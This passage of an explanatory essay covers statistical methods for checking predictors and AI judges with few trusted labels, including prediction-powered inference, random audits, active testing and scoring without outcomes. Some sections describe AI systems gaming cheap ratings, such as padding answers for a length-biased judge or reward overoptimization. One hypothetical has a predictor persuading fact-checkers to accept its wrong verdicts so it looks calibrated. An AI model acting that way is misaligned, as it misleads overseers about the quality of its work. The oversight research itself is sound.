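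Suppose N claims have only a quick rating f, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Another n claims, picked at random, have both a quick rating and a trusted label y. The estimated share of true claims is

(average of f over the N claims) + (average of y − f over the n checked claims).

The first part is precise but biased, and the second part estimates the bias. The variance of the estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n.

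For example, suppose quick raters call 72% of 10,000 claims true. Fact-checkers then examine 100 others, with these results:

| | Actually true | Actually false |
|---|---|---|
| Quick rating "true" | 55 | 15 |
| Quick rating "false" | 3 | 27 |

The quick raters called 70 of these 100 claims true, but only 58 were. They overstated the share by 12 points, so the corrected estimate is 72% − 12% = 60%.

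| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 quick ratings alone | 72% | ±0.9 points |
| 100 checks alone | 58% | ±9.7 points |
| Both, with the formula above | 60% | ±8.0 points |
| Both, with the best weight on the ratings | 59% | ±7.5 points |

The quick ratings alone have by far the smallest margin of error, but it covers only chance and leaves out the 12-point bias.

The last row multiplies every quick rating by a weight, here about 0.68. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight. A weight of 0 ignores the quick ratings, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above, which can be worse than using the checks alone if the ratings are only weakly related to the truth. *PPI++* (2023) picks the weight automatically and finds that the resulting estimate is essentially never worse than with a weight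 of 0 or 1.

With many quick ratings and the best weight, the variance is approximately

Var(y)(1 − ρ²)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between quick ratings and trusted labels. In the example, ρ² is about 0.41, so the quick ratings cut the number of checks needed by about 41%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, at which each check is worth about one and a half.

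In this example, 60 checks with quick ratings are as informative as 100 checks without them, which saves 200 hours. But if people supply the 10,000 ratings at 30 seconds each, the rating takes 83 hours, so the net saving is about 117. More careful ratings can take more time than they save. The 2018 volunteers spent up to eight minutes on each political statement, and if about half the statements were true, their answers had a ρ² of only about 0.15. At eight minutes each, 10,000 such answers could take over 1,300 hours and would save only 15 checks, or 75 hours. The method therefore makes most sense when an AI supplies the ratings at almost no cost.

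The method also requires the checked claims to be a random sample, or at least a sample in which each claim's chance of selection is known. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), whoever makes the quick ratings must not have used the checked answers. An AI rater trained on the same 100 verdicts would make unusually few mistakes on them, so the correction would be too small.

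### Why a correct average doesn't give correct probabilities

We can't tell from the 60% estimate which claims are true. Subtracting the 12-point bias from every rating would turn each "true" into 88% and each "false" into −12%, which isn't a valid probability.

Recalibration does better. Of the checked claims that quick raters called true, 55 of 70 (79%) were true. Of those they called false, 3 of 30 (10%) were true. These rates can be used as probabilities, but each is estimated from only part of the checked sample. Claims with the same quick rating also get the same probability, so a false claim that is convincing enough to be rated true gets 79%.

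A predictor's own probabilities, used as quick ratings, can't reduce the number of checks needed to test its calibration. Calibration is a set of averages, one for each stated probability. All the claims that the predictor gives 90% have the same rating, so within that group the rating has no correlation with the truth.

Ratings from a second source could reduce the number of checks needed to tell 90% accuracy from 80%. If the ratings had a squared correlation (ρ²) of 0.4 with the truth within the group, the number would fall from 69 to about 41. A correlation that high would be hard to achieve, because the second source would have to recognize many of the mistakes that the predictor made with 90% confidence.

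### AI judges compared with workers

Ratings from real AI judges can fall far short of a ρ² of 0.4. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, October 2026) compared scores from 33 versions of AI judges, which differed in their models and instructions, with 4,501 ratings by people with experience in the relevant occupation. These workers had rated AI answers to tasks from their jobs on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant the answer was usable without edits.

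The table shows some of the results. Random guessing would put 50% of pairs in the right order.

| Judge | Average score minus workers' average | Answers rated usable | Pairs in the same order as workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 0 | 61% | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −3.23 | 3% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.12 | 78% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on other workers' ratings | −0.65 | 51% | 66% |
| Formula based on word frequencies | −0.05 | 44% | 64% |

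A judge can agree with workers about which answers are better and still disagree about how good they are. If a worker rates five answers 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both rank the answers in the same order. But if an answer needs at least a 7 to be usable, the worker finds three usable answers and the judge finds none.

How developers choose a judge therefore matters. When Lyu and Thompson chose the judge with the best ordering on half of the tasks, its estimate of the usable share on the other half was off by an average of 10.5 percentage points. Choosing the judge with the best estimate of that share instead reduced the average error to 5.8 points.

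Recalibration against workers' ratings cut the average bias to at most 0.003 points on the nine-point scale, but individual ratings remained hard to predict. The best recalibrated judge explained only 8.5% of their variation, with a typical error of 1.85 points, compared with 1.94 for always predicting the average. For the share of usable answers, a constant prediction removed the bias about as well as any judge did, so being right on average required no information about individual answers.

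With an R² this low, prediction-powered inference can't save much work. Even with the best weight, it can reduce the estimate's standard deviation by at most 1 − √(1 − 0.085), or about 4.3%. In practice, Lyu and Thompson found no consistent gain. The typical estimate varied as much as one based on workers' ratings alone, and their main method gave wider confidence intervals at every number of labels they tried.

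Disagreement among workers may explain some of the judges' errors. Only one worker rated each answer, so it is unknown how often two workers would have agreed. If they would often have disagreed, even an ideal judge could not have predicted individual ratings well. Several of the models were also small or no longer the latest, so newer ones might do better.

### Where cheap labels have saved work

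Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, found larger gains. They studied whether language models gave different answers to the same question about the 2024 US election when the prompt described the user differently. An AI model scored how much each pair of answers differed, and people rated the same pairs.

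Emmenegger and colleagues treated each combination of a language model and two user descriptions as a separate task with few human ratings. For each task, they used the other tasks to learn how AI scores related to human ratings, then corrected the result with that task's own ratings. This made the confidence intervals substantially narrower when human ratings were scarce.

They also proved when such sharing can help. It gives no lasting gain over the best weight if the other tasks show only that the AI's scores should all be doubled or raised by a fixed amount, because neither change affects the correlation with human ratings. A gain requires a curved relationship between AI scores and human ratings, for example if human ratings barely change as AI scores rise from 0 to 0.5 but change a lot above that.

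The result was probably better partly because they averaged several people's ratings of each pair, which removes much of the random disagreement that may have limited the judges in Lyu and Thompson's study. Averaging also means each trusted label takes more work to produce.

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes a way to label a whole dataset with only a small share of errors. An AI labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score. Experts label a random sample, which shows how often the AI is wrong at each level of uncertainty. They then label the items the AI is most uncertain about, until the share of wrong labels in the dataset is very likely below a chosen limit.

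Suppose an AI labels 10,000 claims, and at most 5% of the labels may be wrong. The AI is wrong on 1% of the 8,000 claims it is sure about and 30% of the other 2,000, which makes 680 errors. If experts label 600 of the uncertain claims, about 500 errors remain. If the AI's uncertainty were unrelated to its errors, experts would have to label about 2,650 claims to get the same result. Neither figure includes the extra labels needed to confirm the error rate. The reduction in expert labels therefore comes from the AI's ability to recognize its likely mistakes, which is the hardest ability to verify when labels are scarce.

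Lyu and Thompson cite a 2025 proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that an AI judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit matters most for the newest models, because no better AI is available to judge them.

Adding more judges may not help much, because they can make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites research in which a panel of AI judges was worth only a few independent votes because of shared errors. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends first using automatic scores to organize a simple sample for people to judge, then adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to justify their cost.

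### Optimizing for quick approval

So far, the quick ratings have covered a fixed set of claims or answers. The danger grows when a system uses quick ratings to choose or produce new ones. Evans and colleagues give the example of a student who wants video lectures on recent Chinese history. A site can learn from clicks and likes to avoid lectures that are inaudible or off-topic, because quick and careful judgments agree about those. But a lecture can look useful and still be full of mistakes that only hours of research would expose.

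Suppose a site has 1,000 lectures of three kinds, rated out of 10:

| Kind of lecture | Number | Quick rating | Careful rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaudible or off-topic | 500 | 2 | 2 |
| Clear and accurate | 400 | 7 | 8 |
| Polished but full of errors | 100 | 9 | 3 |

Quick ratings of lectures have a 0.75 correlation with careful ratings, but they are a poor substitute when selecting only the top-rated lectures. Recommending only lectures with a quick rating of at least 7 raises the average careful rating from 4.5 to 7, but recommending only those with the highest quick rating lowers it to 3, which is worse than choosing at random. The correlation is high because most lectures are easy to judge, so it is weak evidence of how accurate quick ratings are for the few that a strong optimizer will pick.

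A small random check could easily miss the problem. Only one lecture in ten is polished but wrong, so a random sample of ten has a 35% chance of containing none. The problem can also get worse, since lecturers who notice what the site recommends may spend less effort on research and more on presentation.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this kind of drift in 2022. They used one large model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to imitate its ratings. Then they optimized a language model's answers to get high ratings from the smaller models. The large model's ratings rose at first but eventually fell, while the smaller models' ratings kept rising. Human judges could behave differently, but using a model let the researchers get a stand-in for careful human ratings at every stage.

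Lyu and Thompson's results suggest one way this could happen with real judges. Among answers that workers had rated equally, the Qwen judge trained on workers' ratings tended to score longer answers higher, by about half a point for an answer one standard deviation longer than average (on a logarithmic scale). A system rewarded by this judge could raise its score by padding its answers. Checking the judge against trusted labels only once, before the system's training starts, would not show how often the system later exploits this weakness.

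### Making careful judgments cheaper

Developers can try to reduce the work that careful judgments take, instead of relying on quick ones. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed building the training signal for a hard problem from solutions to easier ones. This method, iterated amplification and distillation, motivated Ought's project.

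To judge Romney's claim, a person could ask AI assistants for the state's spending in each year, the inflation rate and the usual meaning of "cut" in budget debates, then combine the answers into a verdict (amplification). After many such cases, developers would train a model to predict the verdicts directly (distillation). In the next round, people could use the new model to help judge harder claims. If each verdict took 30 minutes of human time instead of five hours, people could produce ten times as many in the same total time.

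But mistakes can spread from one round to the next. If a verdict depends on six smaller answers, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is 74%. A model trained on these verdicts would learn some of the mistakes and repeat them in later rounds. Good probabilities for the smaller answers would help, because the person could check the most doubtful ones. Amplification therefore needs some of the calibration it is supposed to help produce. Christiano and colleagues tested their method on algorithmic problems, which have definite answers and split neatly into parts, but judgments about politics or scientific papers may lack these properties.

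Another approach is to write down how experts make their judgments. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, did this. Its staff spent several hundred hours interviewing experts and turned their reasoning into written standards. Other experts labelled examples using these standards, and the staff adjusted an AI judge until it reproduced the labels as well as it could.

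When experts judged whether AI answers about the news were neutral, their agreement score was 0.72 (1 is full agreement). The AI judge scored 0.86 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines how many of the relevant cases it found with how many of its positive verdicts were right. F1 doesn't measure calibration, because it counts only the judge's verdicts, not its confidence in them.

Written standards also change what the label means. Requiring fact-checkers to adjust spending for inflation would make their verdicts on Romney's claim more consistent, but it would also settle in advance whether to adjust, which careful people could disagree about. A model trained on those verdicts would predict the result of applying the rule, which may differ from what Alice would conclude after her own research.

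AI can also help the experts directly, as it did in the *DeepFact* experiment by Huang and colleagues. But it is risky to test an AI on labels that it, or a similar AI, helped produce. Suppose a predictor states 90% confidence but is right 80% of the time. It also helps the fact-checkers and persuades them to accept half of its wrong verdicts. It will then seem right 90% of the time and look perfectly calibrated. More labels of this kind would only reinforce the false result, but a few dozen from experts who worked without the AI could expose it.

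### When the trusted label is wrong

Even experts are sometimes wrong, so an excellent predictor scored against their judgments can look overconfident unless someone measures the experts' error rate.

A capable model can help find these errors. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues found mistakes in experts' solutions by re-examining GPT-6 Astra's answers that didn't match them. After the final runs, an automated analysis also found two questions that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so the researchers accepted more than one answer to each.

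Comparing an answer with the key can go wrong too. In one of the physics tests that Ansari and colleagues examined, a model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the key had √6P/18. The two are equal, but the automatic grader gave the model no credit. On another test, CMT-Benchmark, experts had to repair 29 of the 50 questions and drop one.

Reviewing only disagreements misses cases where the model and the answer key are wrong in the same way. This was unlikely in *TheoPhysEval* because most answers were hard-to-guess numbers, so two independent mistakes would rarely produce the same one.

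When verdicts can only be true or false, a model and a fact-checker who are both wrong about a claim give the same verdict. Suppose a model and the fact-checkers each get 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, and 50 of these are the same claims, perhaps because both relied on the same misleading article. They disagree on 100 claims. A perfect review of those would find 50 errors by the model and 50 by the fact-checkers. The model would then appear to be wrong 5% of the time instead of 10%. If it stated 95% confidence in every verdict, it would look perfectly calibrated while making twice as many mistakes as that confidence implies. Finding the model's other 50 errors would require re-examining claims on which it and the fact-checkers agreed.

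## Choosing which predictions to check

A team that can get only a few trusted labels must choose which predictions to check. If it checks whichever claims are easy or interesting, the results may not generalize well to the rest. Choosing at random avoids this problem and also gives the predictor a reason to be honest about claims that are never checked.

### Random audits

In a random audit, every prediction has a known chance π of being checked. Suppose that a prediction would get a Brier score of S if someone checked it. The auditor records S/π if the draw picks that prediction and 0 if it doesn't. The average recorded score is

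π × S/π + (1 − π) × 0 = S,

the same as if the auditor had checked everything. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. Because the expected score doesn't change, stating one's true probability still gives the best expected score, provided that the predictor can't tell in advance which claims the auditor will check.

The weights matter most when the chance of a check depends on the stated probability. Suppose an auditor checks 20% of the claims given a probability of 90% or less, but only 2% of those given more. A predictor believes that a claim has an 80% chance of being true. Without weights, the predictor's expected penalty is 0.032 for stating 80% and 0.004 for stating 95%, so it does better by exaggerating, because the claim is then less likely to be checked. With weights, the expected penalties are 0.16 and 0.18, so it does better by stating 80%.

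Checking only a random sample adds variance to the estimate. Suppose a predictor gives 90% to each of 1,000 claims and is right about 900 of them. Checking them all would take 5,000 hours and give a Brier score of 0.09. An auditor who picks 50 at random spends 250 hours and multiplies each checked score by 20 before averaging over all 1,000 claims. If five of the 50 are false, the estimate is also 0.09. But the number of false claims in the sample typically varies by about two, and the estimate would be 0.058 with three false claims and 0.122 with seven.

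The variance can also weaken the incentive to be honest. This predictor loses 0.81 points for each false claim in a full check, but in the audit has a 5% chance of losing 16.2 points for each one and otherwise loses nothing. Someone who dislikes large losses and whose pay depends on the score may state probabilities closer to 50% than the ones they believe.

Random audits are bad at finding rare faults. If two of the 1,000 predictions hide a serious fault, the chance that a sample of 50 contains at least one of them is

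1 − (950/1,000 × 949/999) = 9.8%.

An even chance of finding a serious fault would take about 293 checks, and a 95% chance about 776. The audit's estimate of the number of serious faults is still right on average, but that is no use, because the estimate is zero about nine times in ten and nearly always 20 otherwise.

### Forecasting a researcher's verdicts

Random audits also make it possible to pay people for predicting expensive judgments, most of which are never made. *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems* (Gooen, 2018) proposed that people, and later AI systems, predict the results of intensive evaluations of things like research papers and projects. *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a small trial of this idea by Gooen and colleagues.

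The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the claims in non-fiction books. She picked ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution. One was that Britain's laws had favoured industry more than those of continental Europe. She spent three minutes on a first estimate of each claim. Nineteen forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research on each. A random draw selected eight of the ten claims, and she spent six hours judging them. The forecasters didn't know which claims the draw would select, so they had a reason to work on all ten.

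The forecasters' average prediction got a logarithmic score of about −0.5, where 0 is perfect, which Gooen and colleagues compare to being 70% confident of something that turns out true. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored about −4, which is like giving 5% to something that happens. The forecasters therefore predicted her slow judgments much better than her own fast judgments did. A second group, recruited from a website for paid online tasks, also scored about −4, but these workers put in less effort and didn't know who the judge would be.

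This is weak evidence that the method works with sparse checks, because the draw covered 80% of the claims. Van Nostrand also read the forecasters' sources before judging, which could have moved her verdicts towards their predictions. (The organizers had removed the forecasters' opinions, and she didn't change any verdict after seeing the predictions themselves.)

The forecasts also cost about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly. But most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each question. If all 19 forecasters cost the same, two of them would cost about 13% as much as her research. Adding a check of one claim in 20 would bring the total to 18%. That may be too optimistic, because the first person to answer was usually one of the best forecasters.

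### Training on whichever cases are checked

Paul Christiano proposed using random audits to train AI systems as well as to test them. In ordinary training, developers collect labelled examples, train a system and then put it to use. The examples may be unrepresentative from the start or become so as the world changes. Under counterfactual oversight, which Christiano explains in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the system makes each decision before a random draw determines whether a person will evaluate it. The system continues to learn from these evaluations while in use. Because a person might evaluate any decision, the system should do what that person would rate highly in every case.

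Christiano argues that this removes the problem of unrepresentative training data. If the system can't predict the draw, the cases it trains on can't differ noticeably from the cases it meets in use, so a system that does well on the first must also do well on the second. The evaluations are also a fair test, because the system makes each decision before anyone labels it. Christiano thought most projects wouldn't need the full method, and presented it to show that a robust solution with fairly little overhead exists, even for very capable systems.

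The guarantee covers average behaviour, though, so it does little to prevent rare disasters. If people evaluate 5% of decisions, a particular kind of disaster will have happened 20 times on average by the time one is evaluated, and that evaluation comes after the decision. Requiring approval before dangerous decisions take effect would prevent the harm, but it would require knowing which decisions are dangerous.

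Evaluating 5% of decisions can also take far too much work. Christiano, quoted in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016), said that a good evaluation could take several hours for a decision that a machine made in one second. A system that makes a million decisions a day would need 50,000 such evaluations daily. If its developers could complete only 50, a given kind of disaster would happen 20,000 times on average before anyone evaluated a case of it. Some labels also go out of date. A verdict on whether a political claim is true remains useful for training the next model, but a rating of one model's essay is much less informative about the essays its successor will write.

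Rare checks also delay corrections. The earlier predictor stated 80% but was right only 68% of the time after an election campaign changed the mix of claims. If it judges 20 claims a day and fact-checkers audit one of them, the same test as before would need about 77 checks to detect the change. By then, the predictor would have made about 1,540 predictions. A system that adjusts a little after every check would improve sooner, but it would also react to chance results.

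### Picking the most informative cases

Many checks in a random audit confirm what everyone expected. Christiano therefore also suggested asking for feedback on the decisions that would teach the system most, which machine-learning researchers call active learning. In Kumar's profile, Christiano gives the example of a phone that alerts its owner to a calendar event during a call. The phone has never done anything similar, so it can't predict whether the owner minded, and one person's evaluation would settle how it should treat many later calls.

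Picking informative cases to check distorts estimates of calibration. Suppose a predictor gives 80% to each of 1,000 claims. If 90% of the 800 routine claims and 40% of the 200 unusual ones are true, then 800 are true in total and the predictor is calibrated overall. An auditor looking for informative cases checks 10 routine claims and 40 unusual ones. On average, 9 + 16 = 25 of these 50 will be true, so the predictor will look overconfident by 30 percentage points.

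Inverse weighting corrects this. Each checked routine claim stands for 80 claims and each checked unusual claim for 5, so the estimated number of true claims is

9 × 80 + 16 × 5 = 800.

The auditor still learns something valuable from the extra checks, which is that the predictor shouldn't give 80% to unusual claims.

The correction works only if every prediction has some chance of being selected. Many active-learning methods always pick the highest-priority case, so the others have no chance. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) suggests fixing this by occasionally picking a case completely at random.

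They also derive weights for an auditor who picks cases one at a time and never picks the same one twice, so that the chances change as the list gets shorter. If the auditor will make M checks among N predictions, and the mth check had a chance q of being picked at that step, its weight is

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1].

The auditor multiplies each checked score by its weight and averages the results. If every remaining prediction is equally likely to be picked at each step, all the weights are 1. Suppose the auditor checks 50 of 1,000 predictions, so an equal draw would give each one a 1 in 1,000 chance of being picked first. If the first prediction checked had five times that chance, its weight is 0.24, and if it had a fifth of that chance, its weight is 4.8.

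Weights that correct for how predictions were chosen for checking don't necessarily help training. Farquhar and colleagues found that correcting this bias during training improved simple models such as linear regression, but was often useless or harmful for neural networks. A team can therefore weight the labels when estimating calibration and leave the same labels unweighted when training.

### When a predictor directs its own audit

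One way to find informative cases is to check those where the predictor is unsure. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) do this to estimate averages. They adapt the prediction-powered method from the previous section so that a case's chance of being checked depends on the AI's uncertainty about it, then weight each checked case by the inverse of that chance to correct for the uneven sampling. On some datasets, this took less than a fifth as many labels as conventional sampling. Part of the saving comes from the AI's predictions rather than the choice of cases, because the conventional method used no predictions.

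An audit is supposed to find out whether the predictor's uncertainty can be trusted. Suppose an AI has given verdicts on 1,000 claims, with 99% confidence in 900 of them and 70% in the other 100. A team wants to estimate the share of wrong verdicts from about 50 checks. Under a rule in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025), the chance of checking a verdict should be proportional to the square root of its expected squared error. Each 70% verdict would then be about 5.5 times as likely to be checked as each 99% verdict, so the team would check about 19 of the 70% verdicts and 31 of the 99% verdicts.

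| Confident verdicts that are wrong | All verdicts that are wrong | Typical error, equal chances | Typical error, chances based on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as the AI states | 3.9% | 2.7 points | 1.9 points |
| 10% | 12% | 4.8 points | 5.1 points |

Using the AI's confidence to choose the checks roughly halves the variance of the estimate if that confidence is accurate. If the AI is badly overconfident, the estimate is slightly worse than it would be with random checking. In both cases, if the team had checked only the doubtful verdicts and assumed the rest were right, it would have estimated that 3% of the verdicts were wrong.

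Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, developed a safer version that mixes uncertainty-based and equal chances of being checked, according to how good the uncertainty estimates are. They designed it never to do worse than equal chances alone. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) looks for the cases where the model's calibration error is probably highest. But the method has to estimate that error from the cases already labelled, so it has the least information to use when labels are scarcest.

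Another option is to let a different model choose. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used a small model to choose which of a larger model's answers to check, in tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive. In their main comparison, this cut the squared error of the estimated performance by 32% on average, so 50 chosen checks gave about as accurate an estimate as 74 random ones. But the method did badly in one case, which they traced to many wrong labels in the data. The likely reason is that the method rarely picks a mislabelled question that both models confidently answer correctly, and when it does, it gives the apparent mistake a very large weight.

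These tests used simple classification tasks and models that are now old. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends the approach to tasks where models write their own answers. It builds on Neyman allocation, a rule from survey statistics that assigns more checks to larger groups and to groups whose results vary more. On several benchmarks, the method performed nearly as well as if it had known in advance how much each group's results varied.

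### How large a share to check

When quick ratings are also available, a team has to split its budget between rating more claims and checking more of them. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues worked out the best share to check at random. Let c be the cost of a quick rating and C the cost of a check. Let E be the mean squared error of the quick ratings and V the variance of the trusted labels. Then the best share is

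√[(c/C) × E/(V − E)],

as long as E is less than VC/(C + c). Otherwise, the quick ratings are too inaccurate to be useful, and the team should check everything it can afford.

In the previous section's example, 18 of 100 quick ratings were wrong, so E is 0.18, and 58% of the claims were true, so V is about 0.24. If each rating takes 30 seconds and each check takes five hours, the best share of rated claims to check is about 7%. In 1,000 hours, the team could rate about 2,840 claims and check 195 of them. The resulting estimate would have a variance about 22% lower than one based on using all 1,000 hours for 200 checks.

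The formula is hard to use at first because nobody knows E before checking some cases. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues call this a cold start. They found that choosing cases by difficulty helps most when some are much harder than others.

*Metric Match* (2026) selects texts for people to rate so that the sample accurately reflects how closely an AI judge's scores follow human scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* has entrants predict AI systems' results on some test questions from their results on others, partly to find out how much evidence accurate predictions need.

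### Learning from a small number of answers

The methods so far estimate how good a predictor is. Related theory studies how well a learner can predict when it rarely finds out whether it was right. In label-efficient prediction, a learner makes n predictions in a row and can consult N other predictors. After each prediction, it can request the answer, but at most m times in total. Its regret is its total loss minus that of whichever of the N predictors did best overall.

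The textbook *Prediction Learning and Games*, by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi, gives a simple method. The learner starts by trusting all N predictors equally. In each round, it picks one at random, in proportion to its trust in each, and copies that predictor's answer. Then it asks for the true answer with probability ε = m/n. If it gets one, it multiplies its trust in each predictor by

e^(−η × loss/ε),

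where η controls how fast it learns. Dividing the loss by ε is inverse weighting again. If each loss is between 0 and 1, the learner's expected regret is at most

n√(2 ln N / m).

With N predictors and m checks, the bound on regret per prediction is √(2 ln N / m), which doesn't depend on n, the number of predictions. A learner choosing among ten predictors therefore needs the same number of checks for the same guarantee whether it makes ten thousand predictions or ten million. *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) proves that no method can have a much better guarantee. It also shows that the regret per prediction can eventually shrink to zero even if the number of checks grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of n, which doubles when n goes from a thousand to a million.

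The guarantee is less useful when each check takes five hours. With ten predictors and 50 checks, the learner's average loss could be up to 0.30 higher than the best predictor's. If the loss is a Brier score, that bound is useless, because always answering 50% scores 0.25. Lowering the bound to 0.05 takes about 1,840 checks, or 9,200 hours. And if all ten predictors are overconfident, a learner that does as well as the best of them can still be overconfident.

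These bounds assume the worst case, in which an opponent may choose each question to mislead the learner but can't foresee which answers the learner will check. Ordinary problems are often easier. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) describes a learner that checks answers only when they are likely to matter. In simulations with 50,000 predictions and 225 predictors to choose from, it checked far fewer answers than a learner that checked them all, and its regret was only slightly higher.

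### When answers arrive later and later

Label-efficient learners get an answer as soon as they ask for it. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, studied what happens when the wait has no upper limit. They wanted to learn from smaller computations how to predict the results of ones too large to run. Over time, the learner sees the results of larger and larger computations, but it always has to predict even larger ones.

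They use an example about fair coins to show how this can mislead a learner. The learner predicts the first coin once, the second ten times, the third 100 times, and so on. It learns how a coin landed only after making all its predictions about that coin. The best prediction is always 50%, which gives a squared error of 0.25 each time. Suppose another predictor, which they call a gambler, always gives heads a 100% chance.

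If the first three coins land tails and the fourth lands heads, the gambler has been right about only one coin, but that coin accounts for 1,000 of the 1,111 predictions. The gambler's total error is 111, while the honest predictor's is 0.25 × 1,111, or about 278. A learner that copies whoever has the lowest total error will now copy the gambler for the next 10,000 predictions, with a 50% chance of getting them all wrong.

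If a second gambler always bets on tails, no learner can keep its average regret close to zero, because one of the two gamblers gets every prediction about the latest coin right. The honest predictor also has high regret repeatedly, although nobody could have predicted better, so low regret is the wrong goal when answers come this late. Giving later predictions less weight would fix this example, but the problem returns if the number of predictions per coin grows faster.

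Garrabrant and colleagues address this with an algorithm called EvOp, which compares two predictors only on a series of predictions that were each made after the previous one's answer was known. Here, that means one prediction per coin, so a gambler can't benefit from being right thousands of times about the same coin. They proved that if one of the available predictors is the best possible on some series of questions, EvOp's predictions on that series eventually become just as good. But the proof requires that those questions are all eventually answered, and it doesn't apply if the available predictors are good but none is the best possible.

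EvOp also learns extremely slowly. After ten coins, it would have made more than a billion predictions but have only ten results to compare. Garrabrant and colleagues write that calling their bounds on its speed "weak" is an understatement, and they don't consider it a practical algorithm.

Random audits can prevent such delays when somebody can pay to find the answer now. A few early checks on each coin would expose the gambler before it built up a long record, and five hours of research can settle a claim like Romney's. But nobody can find out today whether a forecast about the year 2100 is right, however much they spend.

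## Scoring predictions when no answer arrives

When no outcome is available, several scoring methods compare a forecast with other people's forecasts or with the same forecaster's answers to related questions. These methods give forecasters a reason to think hard and answer honestly, but they can also give top marks to a group whose members are all wrong in the same way.

### The Bayesian truth serum

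In 2004, Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a way to reward honest answers to questions that nobody can check, such as survey questions about opinions. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what percentage of people will give each possible answer. The score for an answer is

ln(share of people who gave it / average share that people predicted),

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than people predicted. A separate logarithmic score rewards accurate predictions of the percentages.

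The method relies on people treating their own impression as evidence of what others will think. Suppose that 60% of experts will see a flaw in a paper if it has one, and 20% will think they see one if it doesn't. Before reading it, they all give the paper a 50% chance of being flawed. Experts who see a flaw raise this to 75%, so they predict that 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% of experts will answer "flawed". Those who see no flaw lower it to 33% and predict that 33% will. If everyone else is honest, an expert's answer gets these scores:

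| Answer | Score if paper is flawed | Score if paper is sound | Expected by an expert who saw a flaw | Expected by an expert who saw none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Flawed" | +0.34 | −0.59 | +0.11 | −0.28 |
| "Sound" | −0.34 | +0.24 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

Both kinds of expert expect to do best by answering honestly. Prelec proved that the same is true of anyone who expects the others to be honest, as long as there are many respondents who start from the same beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule. The organizer doesn't need to know those starting beliefs. But dishonest outcomes can also be stable. If everyone else reversed their answers and predictions, an expert would do best by reversing theirs too.

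The method rewards honest impressions, whether or not they are correct. Suppose the 60% who saw a flaw had all learned the same outdated statistical rule, and the paper has no flaw. The scores depend only on what people answered and predicted, so these experts would still get +0.34, and those who rightly saw no flaw would get −0.34. In 2017, Prelec and two colleagues proposed taking the surprisingly common answer as the group's verdict. This can overrule a mistaken majority if a minority knows the truth and also knows that most people don't. It can't help if hardly anyone knows the truth.

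The truth serum also collects verdicts rather than probabilities of being right. An expert who is 51% sure that the paper is flawed gets the same score for that answer as one who is 99% sure, so the method can't measure calibration.

### Predicting what another group will say

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for scoring numerical forecasts. It divides skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast, and the prize shrinks with the square of the error. Someone who expects the other team to be accurate should therefore submit their own best estimate of the truth.

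Forecasters might also agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They would win if they all said zero, or all said 100 million after a quick search, or all said 500 million after careful modelling. If everyone knows that Anna always works hard and expects hard work to lead everyone to the same number, only the careful answer remains stable.

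That last assumption is doubtful for some of the questions people most want to use the method on. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend it for topics such as long-range scenarios and the effects of policies meant to reduce catastrophic risks. But in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about such risks after months of debate.

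Forecasters may also hold back information that they think the other team lacks. Karger, Monrad and colleagues reply that large teams miss little. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But even if someone finds it, the team's median will hardly move unless whoever found it convinces the others.

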